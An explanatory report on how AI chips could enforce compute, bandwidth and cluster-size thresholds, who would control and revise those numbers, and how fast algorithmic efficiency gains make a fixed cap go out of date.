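# Who sets and revises the thresholds that AI chips enforce

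## What thresholds could a chip enforce, and where is the number kept?

Training an AI model means running it over a very large body of data and adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, after each step. Developers do this in data centres on AI chips, which are processors built for this arithmetic. They measure the work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Models trained with more computation have tended to be more capable, so lawmakers have used total FLOP as a rough marker of risk. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk. A US executive order of October 2023, revoked in January 2025, required developers to report training runs above 10^26 FLOP. Both relied on figures that developers supplied themselves, as Ansari notes in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*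 (2026).

Several groups of researchers have proposed building limits into AI chips themselves. A chip would measure its own work or connections and, past a set threshold, block, slow or report the computation. The main reason for using such chips between states, according to Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, is that rivals will not accept limits without proof that the other side is keeping to them, and no inspector exists whom all the major powers would let into their data centres. No AI chip is publicly known to enforce such a threshold under an international agreement. The mechanisms described here are designs unless a shipped product is named.

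The designs use three kinds of threshold: a total amount of computation, a limit on network bandwidth (how much data a chip can exchange per second), and a limit on how many chips may be linked. The last two limit training indirectly, because training a frontier model takes thousands of chips that constantly exchange intermediate results.

### Offline licensing

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, worked out a minimal version of offline licensing, in which a chip stops when its permission runs out. A regulator issues a small signed file, the usage licence, for each chip. It contains the chip's identity number, a serial number for the licence, and an allowance of work counted in clock cycles, the ticks that pace a processor. The chip then goes through these steps:

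1. On starting up, it looks in its memory for a licence with its own identity number, a valid signature from the regulator, and a serial number higher than that of any licence it has used before.
2. If it finds one, it permanently records the serial number as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
3. It runs normally while the meter counts down.
4. At zero it halts and looks for another licence.

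The chip needs no network connection, since the owner can deliver the file to it by any route. Petrie's sample licence allows 10^15 clock cycles, which is a little under six days on a chip running at two billion cycles a second.

This allowance limits how much one chip can be used, whatever it is computing. Petrie chose clock cycles because any chip can count them and the aim was to switch chips on for approved owners and off for everyone else. A regulator who wanted to cap a single training run would have to set the allowance based on the number of chips an owner holds, and the owner could still use the whole allowance on one model. Ansari describes a gentler variant, proposed in a 2024 RAND report, in which the chip falls to 1% of its normal performance when the licence expires.

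### The fixed set

The same RAND report introduced the fixed set, which restricts fast networking to a predetermined group of chips, or pod, without limiting the amount of computation. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) explain how it would work in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*. Each chip comes authorised to exchange data at full speed with the other chips in its pod, while traffic outside the pod must pass through a much narrower channel. A security component in the hardware checks for extra chips and altered firmware (the low-level software that a chip loads first), and disables the pod's chips if it finds either.

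Someone therefore has to choose the size of the pod and the bandwidth out of it. Ansari reports a proposed bandwidth limit of less than 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, from a request for comment by the US Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that runs American export controls. That would be a drastic cut. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Part II* of a three-part study of hardware guarantees, give 900 gigabytes per second for the fast link between NVIDIA's H100 chips and 128 for the route to the wider network. Ansari found no published analysis of what bandwidth would prevent frontier training while leaving other scientific computing usable.

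Chips in large clusters break regularly and are awkward to replace in a pod with a closed membership list. O'Gara and colleagues therefore also describe an adjustable cap. Each chip has a cryptographic identity, checks the identity of any chip that tries to connect, and accepts connections only up to a permitted number. A regulator could sign a new number, and chips that found a lower one at their next check would drop the excess connections. O'Gara and colleagues consider it an open research question whether such remote changes could be made secure. They also note that the closed list and the adjustable cap share a weakness, since a few compromised devices could act as bridges between pods, carrying only the averaged updates that each pod needs from the others.

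### flexHEG

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most ambitious of the three designs. Petrie and colleagues would put each AI chip, or a small group of them, in a sealed enclosure with a much simpler second processor, called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the AI chip passes by this processor, which checks the work against the rules and thresholds currently in force, called the ruleset. It can then sign a statement that the owner has complied, or block the operation. If anybody opens the enclosure, sensors wipe the secret keys inside and can also blow microscopic fuses that ruin the chip.

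A ruleset could contain any of the three kinds of threshold. To limit the number of linked chips, a guarantee processor encrypts outgoing data so that only approved recipients can read it. In a version described by Petrie and Aarne, the processor must first get permission from an outside authority to send data to those recipients, and the permission can include a bandwidth limit. Petrie and colleagues also suggest a restrictive baseline ruleset that applies when a device's current ruleset expires. This baseline would let any sufficiently small cluster keep running.

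Counting the FLOP behind a model is harder, because thousands of chips contribute to it. A single running total would soon count some operations twice. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 FLOP and passes the result to another, which performs 1,000 and sends back a new result labelled "3,000". If the first chip adds that label to its own 2,000, it records 5,000 instead of 3,000. Petrie and Aarne avoid this with a log that has a separate entry for every contributing chip. Each guarantee processor attaches its whole log to the data it sends. The receiver adds entries for any chips it has not yet recorded, and for the rest keeps the higher count. The sum of the entries is then the most computation that could have influenced the data. For a million chips the log would take up about 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the gigabytes that these chips already exchange.

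### Definitions can move the limit too

A log of this kind still needs a rule for data that arrives from outside, because a developer could stop a training run just below the cap, save the half-trained model, and load it again as if it were training data that had taken no computation to produce. Petrie and Aarne consider two defences. An auditor could inspect incoming data and vouch that people produced it. Or the device could impose a delay, accepting outside data only if an auditor or a public ledger confirmed that the same data existed some months earlier.

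They illustrate the delay with a cap of 10^26 FLOP and a wait of three months. They write that a developer would need 10 restarts and at least 30 months to reach 10^27 by chaining runs together. That is one restart too many, because ten runs of 10^26 make 10^27 and the first needs no wait. The developer would need nine restarts and 27 months of waiting, plus the time the runs take.

If the cap stays at 10^26 but the delay is shortened to one month, the same developer reaches 10^27 after nine months of waiting. With a one-year delay, the wait is nine years. If the runs are quick, a developer can start four in a year with a three-month delay and twelve with a one-month delay, which triples the computation that can go into one model even though the cap hasn't changed. Whoever sets the delay therefore also sets the effective cap. An agreement that made the 10^26 figure hard to change but left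 the delay to a technical annex would also leave much of the decision about the effective cap to that annex.

Other definitions have the same character, if less dramatically:

- **Small inputs.** Petrie and Aarne would let small amounts of unexplained data in without delay, up to some running total, and someone has to choose the total.
- **Measurement.** They list several ways for a chip to arrive at its FLOP count, among them built-in counters and estimates from power use. These need not agree.
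- **Discarded work.** Their log follows data from chip to chip, so it can miss computation whose results a chip never sends on, such as failed attempts at generating synthetic training examples.
- **Exports.** Once weights leave flexHEG devices unencrypted, their owner can train them further or merge them with others on ordinary chips. Petrie and colleagues guess that this would gain no more than another factor of ten in computation would, and advise setting the limits for exported models conservatively. A factor of ten is also the distance between the European and the American reporting thresholds.

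### Which chips the rules cover

All the numbers so far are run-time thresholds, which determine what a chip does while it is working. A separate scope threshold, a level of chip performance written into a law or treaty, determines which chips must carry the mechanism. American export controls already use performance levels to define which chips are restricted. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) make the same distinction in *How to Catch a GPU*. An agreement of this type needs a quantity of computation above which a violation becomes possible, and it also has to specify which types of chip to track.

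A new run-time threshold can in principle apply to a chip that has been in a data centre for years, but a new scope threshold mostly affects chips not yet sold, because changing the law does not add the necessary security features to chips built without them. A strict run-time threshold also achieves little if the scope threshold is too high, since buyers can link many weaker chips that fall outside the rules. O'Gara and colleagues mention customers who did something similar, buying large numbers of gaming processors and connecting them for AI training in breach of NVIDIA's terms of service.

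### Signing keys, secure boot and rollback protection

A chip needs to tell a genuine threshold from one that its owner has entered. All of the designs use digital signatures for this. A regulator or vendor signs the file containing the threshold with a secret key. The chip stores a matching public key, which lets it check signatures but not produce them. If anyone changes even one digit of the file, the check fails.

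With secure boot, the chip verifies the signature on its firmware at power-on, before running it, so an owner cannot substitute a version with the limit removed. However, Petrie and Aarne describe an attack in which someone disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment of the check, causing chips without defences to run the false firmware.

Old firmware is a separate problem because an earlier version, with a looser threshold or none at all, still has a valid signature. Rollback protection addresses this with a counter in the chip that can only go up. The chip will not load firmware whose version number is below the counter. Petrie warns that a faulty release remains usable on every chip whose counter has not yet moved past it. Returning to an earlier, looser threshold requires signing a new release with a higher version number. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100, which Petrie quotes,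 lists both secure boot and rollback protection, so these features are already on the market.

### Four places to keep the number

The number itself can sit at four different depths in this machinery, and the depth largely settles who can change it.

| Where the number sits | Who can change it | How soon a change takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| The silicon | The chip designer, for future chips only | Roughly 4 to 8 years |
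| The firmware | The holder of the firmware signing key, normally the vendor | When owners install the new release |
| A signed parameter file | The parties whose public keys the firmware recognises | When owners install the new file |
| A short-lived usage licence | The regulator, or whoever else signs licences | When the licences already issued run out |

Petrie and Aarne allow one to four years to get a change into all the leading chip designs. They then add 2.7 to 3.9 years for older chips to stop mattering at the frontier, based on data from the research institute Epoch AI. By their estimate, a change in silicon therefore takes 3.7 to 7.9 years in all. One advantage of etching a number into the chip is that nobody can loosen it with a stolen key. The fixed set is close to this arrangement because the pod's membership is settled before use.

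Firmware is far quicker. Petrie guesses that a vendor could write a first working version of offline licensing in three months and a more robust one in six. Changing a number in existing firmware would be a trivial edit, but each edit requires another complete, tested release.

A parameter file avoids that by separating the values from the code that reads them. Petrie and Aarne suggest that changing such a file, within a specified range, might need fewer signatures than changing the whole system. The firmware might accept any cap between 10^25 and 10^27 FLOP and let a regulator or a vote among several parties choose within that range, though whoever set the range would have made the larger decision.

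Each renewal of a usage licence sets the threshold again, so a change can be delayed only until the licences already issued run out, including any the owner has saved up. Very short licences burden the owner and may also run into a hardware limit. Petrie proposes recording used licences in the same kind of one-way memory that holds the rollback counter, and guesses that a chip has only tens or hundreds of spare bits there. If each licence used one bit, 100 bits would last just under two years with weekly licences and a little over eight years with monthly ones. Petrie also suggests having the chip request new authorisation each time it starts, which avoids the shortage but makes the system more complicated.

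The four places are not independent, so control over a number also requires control over whatever that number depends on. In Petrie's design, the regulator's public key is part of the firmware, which the vendor signs. A regulator may issue every licence and still depend on a vendor who could replace the regulator's key in the next release.

### How close the mechanisms are to working

In an April 2026 review, Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms on a four-step scale. On-chip counting of FLOP, hardware-enforced licensing, built-in off-switches and flexHEG are all rated "requires R&D", which means they are plausible but have no working prototype. Networking limits built into the chip and schemes that require several parties to jointly approve a training run are in the lowest class, "speculative". Limits on cluster size imposed from outside the chip are rated near-term. Ansari based the ratings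 on the literature, not tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. The rating for flexHEG may be slightly too low, since Petrie and Aarne mention an early prototype that relies on measurements of power use.

Petrie's claim that offline licensing could be ready within a year is compatible with this because it assumes a weaker attacker. Petrie's firmware version is meant to make evasion unreliable or expensive, and Petrie concedes that it would not withstand physical attacks on the hardware. Ansari likewise calls licensing near-term when it builds on the security features of existing commercial chips, and reserves the lower rating for versions that could resist a state with the chip in its own laboratory. A treaty between major powers would need this more resistant kind of licensing.

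Some components already exist. According to Ansari, the H100 has counters for FLOP and for traffic on its links, although NVIDIA designed them to find faults, not to resist a dishonest owner. Intel has sold processor features that a customer unlocks with a licence. Slowing a chip down by degrees is less advanced. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (Ma, Forzani and colleagues, 2026) reports cutting performance by up to 80%, but only in a simulator.

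Treaty proposals already include limits enforced by chips, although the engineering is unfinished. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, five include limits on bandwidth or delays in communication between chips, three include offline licensing through firmware, and two include limits on a chip's FLOP rate or numerical precision. The control regime that Koopmanschap and Barten consider technically sufficient gathers the chips into monitored facilities with inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and keeps the option of cutting the power if the other measures leave doubt. It uses on-chip mechanisms as one layer among several but does not depend on any of the limits above, so people could enforce a threshold before chips were able to.

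## How quickly does a fixed threshold go out of date?

A regulator who caps computation usually wants to limit what models can do. A fixed cap limits this less over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less computation. They improve their training methods, select or generate better data, and train small models on the answers of large ones. If these improvements raise algorithmic efficiency (how little computation a given capability takes) by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C/g^t FLOP after t years.

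If the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year, the regulator would have to divide the cap by g every year to keep that capability out of reach. With g = 3, the compute needed falls to a third in one year and a ninth in two. How long a fixed cap remains useful therefore depends mostly on g, and published values range from about 3 to about 60.

### How researchers estimate g

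The usual historical figure comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They started from a scaling law, an equation that predicts a language model's error L from its number of weights N and its amount of training data D:

L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b

E is the error that would remain however large the model became, and the other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues let the effective values of N and D rise exponentially with the calendar year, so a model from a later year counts as larger than it is. Their data run from 2012 to 2023, and the fitted growth rates imply that the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of about 3 each year. This estimate covers only pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.

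Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, replaced prediction error with a broader measure of ability. Benchmarks, the standard tests for AI models, tend to become too easy within months or a few years, so no single test covers a long period. The team combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks and placed all the models on one capability scale. They then assumed that capability rises with the logarithm of training computation F:

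capability = k log F + b

Here k measures how much extra computation increases capability, and b measures the quality of the methods and data. Estimating k requires models that differ in size but share the same methods and data. The team had three such families, Meta's LLaMA, LLaMA 2 and LLaMA 3.1, with four models in each, and the average k was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

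That result depends heavily on twelve models. The LLaMA 2 family alone gives a factor of 4 a year, and LLaMA 3.1 gives 20. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1 to 50, where 1 would mean no progress. When they followed the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to 9, with a range of 3 to 40.

The highest estimates use a more direct method. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracks how the least training computation used to reach a given capability level fell between 2023 and 2025. The capability levels come from an index of ten benchmarks compiled by the firm Artificial Analysis, and the computation figures come from Epoch AI. The median fall across capability levels is 16-fold a year, and an average using weights that the author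 chose by judgement is 57-fold, rounded up to 60 in the title. After considering other evidence, the author settled on 20-fold, with 80% confidence in a range of 2 to 200.

The rates for single capability levels in MIRI's full post range from about 2 to about 30,000 a year, and some rest on only two or three record-setting models. One critic in the comments took this spread as a sign that the method was unreliable. The critic also suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, had inflated the result. When the author repeated the analysis without them, the weighted average fell to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and the critic withdrew the point about the two models. Both then forecast how much computation it would take to match a September 2025 DeepSeek model a year later. The author's forecast implied a twentyfold reduction and the critic's about a thirteenfold one, so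 they disagreed less about the likely outcome than about the method. The critic still thought that test scores overstate the real rate, because developers tune newer models more closely to the tests.

In February 2026 Anson Ho, the lead author of the 2024 and 2025 studies, reviewed the field in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* and gave a best guess of a factor of 10 a year, with an 80% confidence range of 2 to 50. This includes post-training, the later stages that turn a text predictor into an assistant or a problem-solver, for which few public figures exist. Ho calls the evidence "pretty shoddy" and accepts an objection to one of the earlier models from another researcher, Parker Whitfill. Because that model treated all developers as having equally good methods at any given time, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower. The estimates are also not fully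 independent, since Ho worked on three of them and MIRI's relies on Epoch AI's data.

### Why the estimates differ, and which one suits a cap

Much of the gap between 3 and 60 comes from what researchers choose to count. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analysed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using a broad knowledge test called MMLU-Pro. Three different results can be read off their data:

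- Improvements shared across the whole field cut the computation needed for a given score by 7.5 times between the early and late parts of the period. That is between 3 and 4 a year.
- The smallest model from a major developer that could reach a low fixed score needed 50 times less computation by the end, or about 6 a year.
- With small developers included, the reduction was close to 8,000 times, or about 60 a year.

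The annual rates are rough conversions that spread the last two reductions over 26 months, but they are close to the figures from the other studies. A low value of g describes the average developer, and a high value describes the most efficient model built so far.

A treaty needs to constrain even the most efficient violator, which is a reason to plan with the higher figures. However, these include gains from distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities for about 3% of the training computation. Distillation requires a teacher that has already been trained, so if every country obeyed the same cap, no teacher would exceed it, and distillation could only reduce the computation needed for existing capabilities. If a regulator licensed a few developers to exceed the cap, or a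 country outside the agreement exceeded it, others could learn from their models and the faster catch-up rate would apply.

A cap might also slow g in another way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that efficiency gains depend on the scale of training. It compares the transformer, the design behind current language models, with an older design called the LSTM. In one comparison, the efficiency gain was 6.3 times at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times at 3×10^16 FLOP, and extending the trend to 10^23 FLOP gives a gain of more than 20,000 times. Part of the measured progress may therefore come from applying a few old ideas at ever larger scale, and developers would lose that part if a cap stopped their training runs from growing.

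This would be good news for a regulator, but the evidence is too limited to rely on because the experiments stop at 10^18 FLOP, eight orders of magnitude below a cap of 10^26. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists the same gap as a weakness of current data, since most estimates assume equal efficiency gains at every scale.

AI could also raise g, because AI systems already do some of the research that makes training more efficient. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) asks whether this could become self-sustaining, so that progress accelerates with no additional chips or human researchers. This happens in 49% of the simulations. Uncertainty about the current rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all the other inputs together. If progress did accelerate this way, any constant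 g taken from past data would soon be too low.

### A cap of 10^26 FLOP, two years later

The table applies the formula to a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today. The last column gives the time until the same capability takes only 10^24 FLOP.

| g (per year) | FLOP needed after two years | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.1×10^25 | 4.2 years |
| 6 | 2.8×10^24 | 2.6 years |
| 10 | 1.0×10^24 | 2.0 years |
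| 16 | 3.9×10^23 | 1.7 years |
| 60 | 2.8×10^22 | 1.1 years |

Even at the slowest of these rates, a regulator would have to lower a 10^26 cap almost to the European Union's 10^25 within two years to keep it at the same level of capability. At the fastest rate, the cap would have to fall by a factor of 3,600 over the same two years.

As the requirement falls, smaller clusters can meet it. Ansari notes that the revoked US order of 2023 also covered clusters with fast networking that could perform more than 10^20 operations per second. A cluster a hundredth of that size would need a little over three years at full speed to perform 10^26 operations. After two years of progress at g = 6, it could reach the same capability in about a month. Real clusters run well below full speed, which lengthens both times by the same factor.

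The formula also shows why it matters where the threshold is stored. Petrie and Aarne allow 3.7 to 7.9 years for a change in silicon. Over that period, at g = 3, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of 58 to nearly 6,000.

A cap on training computation that nobody revises would still slow AI progress, but not stop it. Ho and colleagues find that the capabilities of the leading models rose by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, roughly the distance between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They estimate that better methods alone would add about 0.3 units a year, with a range of 0.1 to 0.5, if training computation were held constant. On the central figures, a fixed cap would cut the pace of progress by a little under half.

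Contrary to the simplification used so far, models trained with 10^26 FLOP would differ in capability even on the day the cap took effect. After accounting for release date and developer, Mertens and colleagues found that models near the top of the efficiency range were 41 times as compute-efficient as those near the bottom. At g = 6, that spread equals about two years of progress. A cap based on a typical model would therefore already be somewhat out of date for the most efficient one.

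### Limits on bandwidth and on the number of chips

Bandwidth thresholds work only while chips need to communicate constantly, and better training methods can reduce that need. With low-communication methods, each group of chips trains its own copy of the model for a long stretch, and the groups merge their results only occasionally.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) puts the weights of the largest open models at around 1 terabyte. Under the proposed American limit of 1 gigabyte per second outside the pod, sending a full set of weights would take about 17 minutes. Pods that had to exchange weights every few seconds could not train a model together. If they did so once a day, sending and then receiving would take about 34 minutes, or a little over 2% of each pod's time. Compressing the data or computing during the transfer would reduce the lost time further. This rough calculation leaves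 out how much the model's quality suffers when pods merge their weights so rarely, which would decide whether the method was worth using for a frontier model.

Barnett considers several responses. Regulators could limit the total memory of unmonitored clusters, which would help because, in the simplest version of the method, each group must hold a whole copy of the model. They could also lower the permitted cluster size, but they would then have to track many more owners. Internet providers could look for suspicious traffic between sites, although a competent violator might disguise it. A total-FLOP cap is less exposed to this problem. The flexHEG log, for instance, would still add up the work of separate pods if they all used flexHEG chips.

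A limit on the number of chips also weakens because chips improve. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), a survey of how far present trends might continue, puts the long-run growth in computation per dollar at about 1.5 times a year. Price is an imperfect guide to the performance of a single chip, because a new model may be both faster and more expensive. But if performance per chip rose at the same rate, the capacity of a pod with a fixed number of chips would multiply each year by 1.5 from better hardware and by g from better methods, or by 4.5 in total at g = 3 and 9 at g = 6. After two years, one permitted pod could do what would previously have taken 20 to 81 pods.

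Writing the limit in operations per second, as the US order did for clusters, removes only the hardware part of this drift. It also doesn't limit how many pods one owner can buy. Spending on computing hardware has grown about 2.5 times a year over the past decade, according to *From AGI to ASI*, and low-communication training would make extra pods more useful.

A scope threshold set at a fixed performance level becomes both too broad and too narrow over time. As ordinary products improve, some chips for gaming or design work will pass that level and fall under rules that nobody meant for them. Meanwhile, chips just below it become sufficient for more dangerous training, because the training needs less computation.

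### Computation spent outside the main training run

A cap on training computation also assumes that capability comes mainly from the kind of training that the cap counts. This has become less true since late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely.

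Early reasoning models brought a roughly tenfold efficiency gain on some science and mathematics tests, according to Epoch AI's table of estimates. Such gains can allow a more capable model to fall below a fixed computation threshold. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less computation than GPT-4.5 because it concentrated on post-training a smaller model. A cap on training computation set between the two would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed GPT-5, even though GPT-5 scores higher on the scale used by Ho and colleagues (2.65, compared with 2.09 for GPT-4.5).

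A regulator could count reinforcement learning towards the cap, since it runs on the same chips, but it is harder to measure. Much of the work is generating attempts, which resembles ordinary use of a model, so a monitor meant to separate training from use could misclassify it. Petrie and Aarne's log can also miss the failed attempts.

This shift of computation into reinforcement learning cannot continue at its initial speed. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and others said in early 2025 that they could sustain their rate of growth for only one or two more years before reaching the limits of their infrastructure. A threshold that counts only pre-training would still miss whatever share reinforcement learning has reached by then. A cap on the final run also leaves out other computation, including the experiments that make the next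 run more efficient. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that final training runs make up a minority of developers' spending on computation for research.

A training cap does not cover inference, the use of a finished model. Developers can improve a model's answers by letting it compute for longer, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes as a way to add capability after training. An owner could therefore train a model below the cap and make up some of the lost capability by using more computation each time the model runs.

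How serious this is depends on how much extra computation is needed. Barnett notes that if dangerous performance takes a lot of inference, only large clusters could supply it, and an agreement would already be monitoring those. The problem is worse if little inference is needed. A model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on only a few, so once a dangerous model exists, even very small clusters are a concern. Offline licensing suits this case better than a training cap because its allowance also covers inference, but it restricts harmless use just as much.

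### Is it enough to govern the frontier?

Some researchers think this drift matters less than it appears to from the figures. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) argue that efficiency gains also help the developers with the most computation. Large developers use a better method to reach new capabilities while small ones use it to catch up to last year's. The largest developers should therefore encounter dangerous new capabilities first, which gives a government that oversees them time to prepare before those capabilities spread.

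Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, take a similar position on chips outside the flexHEG system. They accept that malicious actors would probably still find small amounts of unregistered computation, but think the system could still govern the most powerful models, which they consider the most likely source of serious risks to international security.

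There is good evidence that computation has kept the leaders ahead. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of frontier models to training computation. Between the best model in the first part of their study period and the best in the last part, training computation grew by a factor of nearly 5,000, while shared improvements in method contributed a gain of 7.5 times. But their data end in March 2025, and their last frontier model is GPT-4.5, which GPT-5 overtook with less computation. Epoch AI likewise observed in February 2026 that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation. The leaders may still be ahead, but training FLOP has become a less reliable way to identify them.

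The argument also works better for a threshold that triggers reporting, testing or a licence than for a hard cap on everybody. With a trigger, the largest developers can keep growing under supervision. A hard cap would remove the advantage the argument relies on, because large and small developers would face the same limit and those with the best methods would lead.

The strongest reason for doubt is that some dangers begin at a fixed level of capability. A model that can guide a novice through making a biological weapon does not become less dangerous because a better model exists elsewhere. Ho's article for Epoch AI raises this case and warns that novices could have enough computation to train such a model themselves shortly after the frontier developers do. Watching whoever is ahead makes sense for dangers that depend on relative strength, such as one state gaining a military lead over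 another. In some kinds of cyberattack, defenders' better models may also offset attackers' older ones.

For dangers of this type, governing the frontier creates a delay, and the formula gives its length. Suppose a supervised developer first reaches the dangerous capability with 10^26 FLOP, and a hidden group can use only 10^24. The group's wait, shown in the last column of the table, is 4.2 years at g = 3, 2.6 at g = 6 and 1.1 at g = 60. If its hardware budget also bought 1.5 times as much computation each year, the wait would shrink to about 3.1, 2.1 and 1.0 years. That could be long enough to develop a vaccine or repair vulnerable software, if the developer recognised the danger promptly and told somebody. If the developer released the weights, or a thief copied them, there would be no wait, because the group would only have to run the model.

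The choice between these views determines whether a threshold should rise or fall. The training computation of the largest models has grown about 5 times a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A threshold meant to cover only the leading developers would have to rise at about that rate, from 10^26 to 2.5×10^27 FLOP in two years. A threshold meant to keep a fixed capability out of reach would have to fall over the same period, to 2.8×10^24 FLOP if g = 6. The two thresholds would then differ by a factor of about 900. Parties to an agreement could accept the same initial figure for opposite reasons, then disagree at the first revision about whether to raise or lower it.

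Barnett, who is concerned with catastrophic dangers at a fixed level, concludes that lowering the cap would not be enough alone. If efficiency kept improving, the cap would eventually fall low enough to cover hardware that no government could track, such as a single consumer graphics card. The agreement that Barnett analyses therefore also restricts research into more efficient general-purpose training and into training across distant sites. Barnett thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would probably need some restriction of this sort. Inspectors would then have to track researchers as well as chips, for instance through regular interviews about their work. Those interviews would be far less useful if AI systems could do the research themselves.

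## Could the chip vendor set the thresholds?

If a threshold needs revising every year or so, chip vendors already have the means to do it. An AI chip with secure boot runs only firmware that its maker has signed. Vendors hold the signing key so that they can deliver repairs and stop attackers from loading false firmware, but it also gives them control over any limit that the firmware enforces.

### What the signing key allows

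In Petrie's offline licensing design, the regulator's public key sits inside the firmware that the vendor signs. To take over the licensing, the vendor could sign a release that replaces the regulator's key with its own and has a higher version number, so that it passes rollback protection. Chips that installed the release would accept the vendor's licences and reject the regulator's. The vendor could also remove the licence check. A vendor can loosen a threshold faster than it can tighten one, because owners would gladly install a release that freed them from a limit but would have a reason to delay one that tightened it.

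One remedy is to store the regulator's key in the hardware, for instance in fuses that the factory burns once and nobody can rewrite. The vendor could not swap the key, but it could still release firmware that did not use it. To prevent that, the permanent circuitry that checks firmware at power-on would have to require the regulator's signature as well as the vendor's. The regulator could then refuse to sign any release that dropped the licence check, but it would need staff who could read the code, and a slow regulator would delay urgent security fixes. The chip would also need a way to retire one key and accept another, in case a thief copies the key or a government moves the job to another agency. NVIDIA's H100 can already revoke keys, according to the product brief that Petrie quotes, but a chip would need the same facility for the regulator's key.

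A regulator might instead try to catch a vendor through device attestation, in which a chip reports its firmware version and signs the report with a key unique to that chip. But in Petrie's description, the manufacturer keeps the list of matching public keys, so the regulator would need its own copy. It would also have to find out what each firmware version does, which the version number doesn't show even when it is genuine. Petrie recommends that outside auditors review the design and that researchers independent of manufacturers try to break it, since manufacturers may care more about keeping costs low and customers undisturbed.

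An honest vendor could still lose control of its key. Petrie warns that somebody could steal the key, or get an employee to add a back door or produce a modified version of the firmware.

### Knowledge and speed

One argument for letting vendors set the thresholds is that they know how their chips work. Whoever sets a threshold should understand how the chip measures its work, how far to trust the measurement, and what a lower limit would break. Petrie found public documentation on the security features of AI chips "quite limited", and could give only a rough estimate of development time because manufacturers do not publish the details of their designs. Vendors also have servers that distribute software, and they can load new firmware and advance the rollback counter before a chip leaves the factory.

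Vendors can also act quickly. If algorithmic efficiency improves tenfold a year, a cap meant to keep a given capability out of reach has to fall by a factor of about 1.8 every three months. A company that regularly releases software could revise the cap that often, but few legislatures could.

### The mining limiter of 2021

NVIDIA has already set a threshold on a mass-market product. In early 2021, miners of the cryptocurrency Ethereum were competing with gamers for graphics cards. Mining meant repeatedly running a mathematical function, called a hash, for a chance at a reward, and graphics cards did this quickly. NVIDIA announced that software for its new GeForce RTX 3060 card would detect Ethereum mining and slow it by around 50% (Wuebbling, 2021, *GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine*).

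NVIDIA decided which activity to limit, by how much and from when. Wuebbling didn't explain why the limit was 50%. The same announcement introduced a separate line of processors for professional miners, so the limit also steered those customers towards another NVIDIA product. A vendor in charge of AI thresholds could similarly sell one chip with a low limit and a more expensive one with a high limit, for reasons unrelated to safety.

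NVIDIA used more than the driver (the software a computer uses to control the card) to enforce the limit. A company spokesman, Bryan Del Rizzo, said a "secure handshake" between the driver, the chip and the card's firmware prevented removal of the limiter, according to TweakTown's *NVIDIA explains 50% crypto mining hash rate drop on GeForce RTX 3060*.

In March 2021, NVIDIA removed the limit by mistake when it sent a new driver, version 470.05, to software developers and people who test early versions of Windows. AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* reports that the driver lacked the complete limiting code, so the RTX 3060 could mine at full speed. In TechRadar's *Did Nvidia just unlock RTX 3060 cryptomining by mistake?*, Del Rizzo says that the driver "inadvertently included code used for internal development" and that NVIDIA had withdrawn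 it. The handshake was meant to stop other people from removing the limiter, and it did not protect against an error in NVIDIA's own release. Requiring a second signature might have helped, but only if the second signatory had tested the driver before signing.

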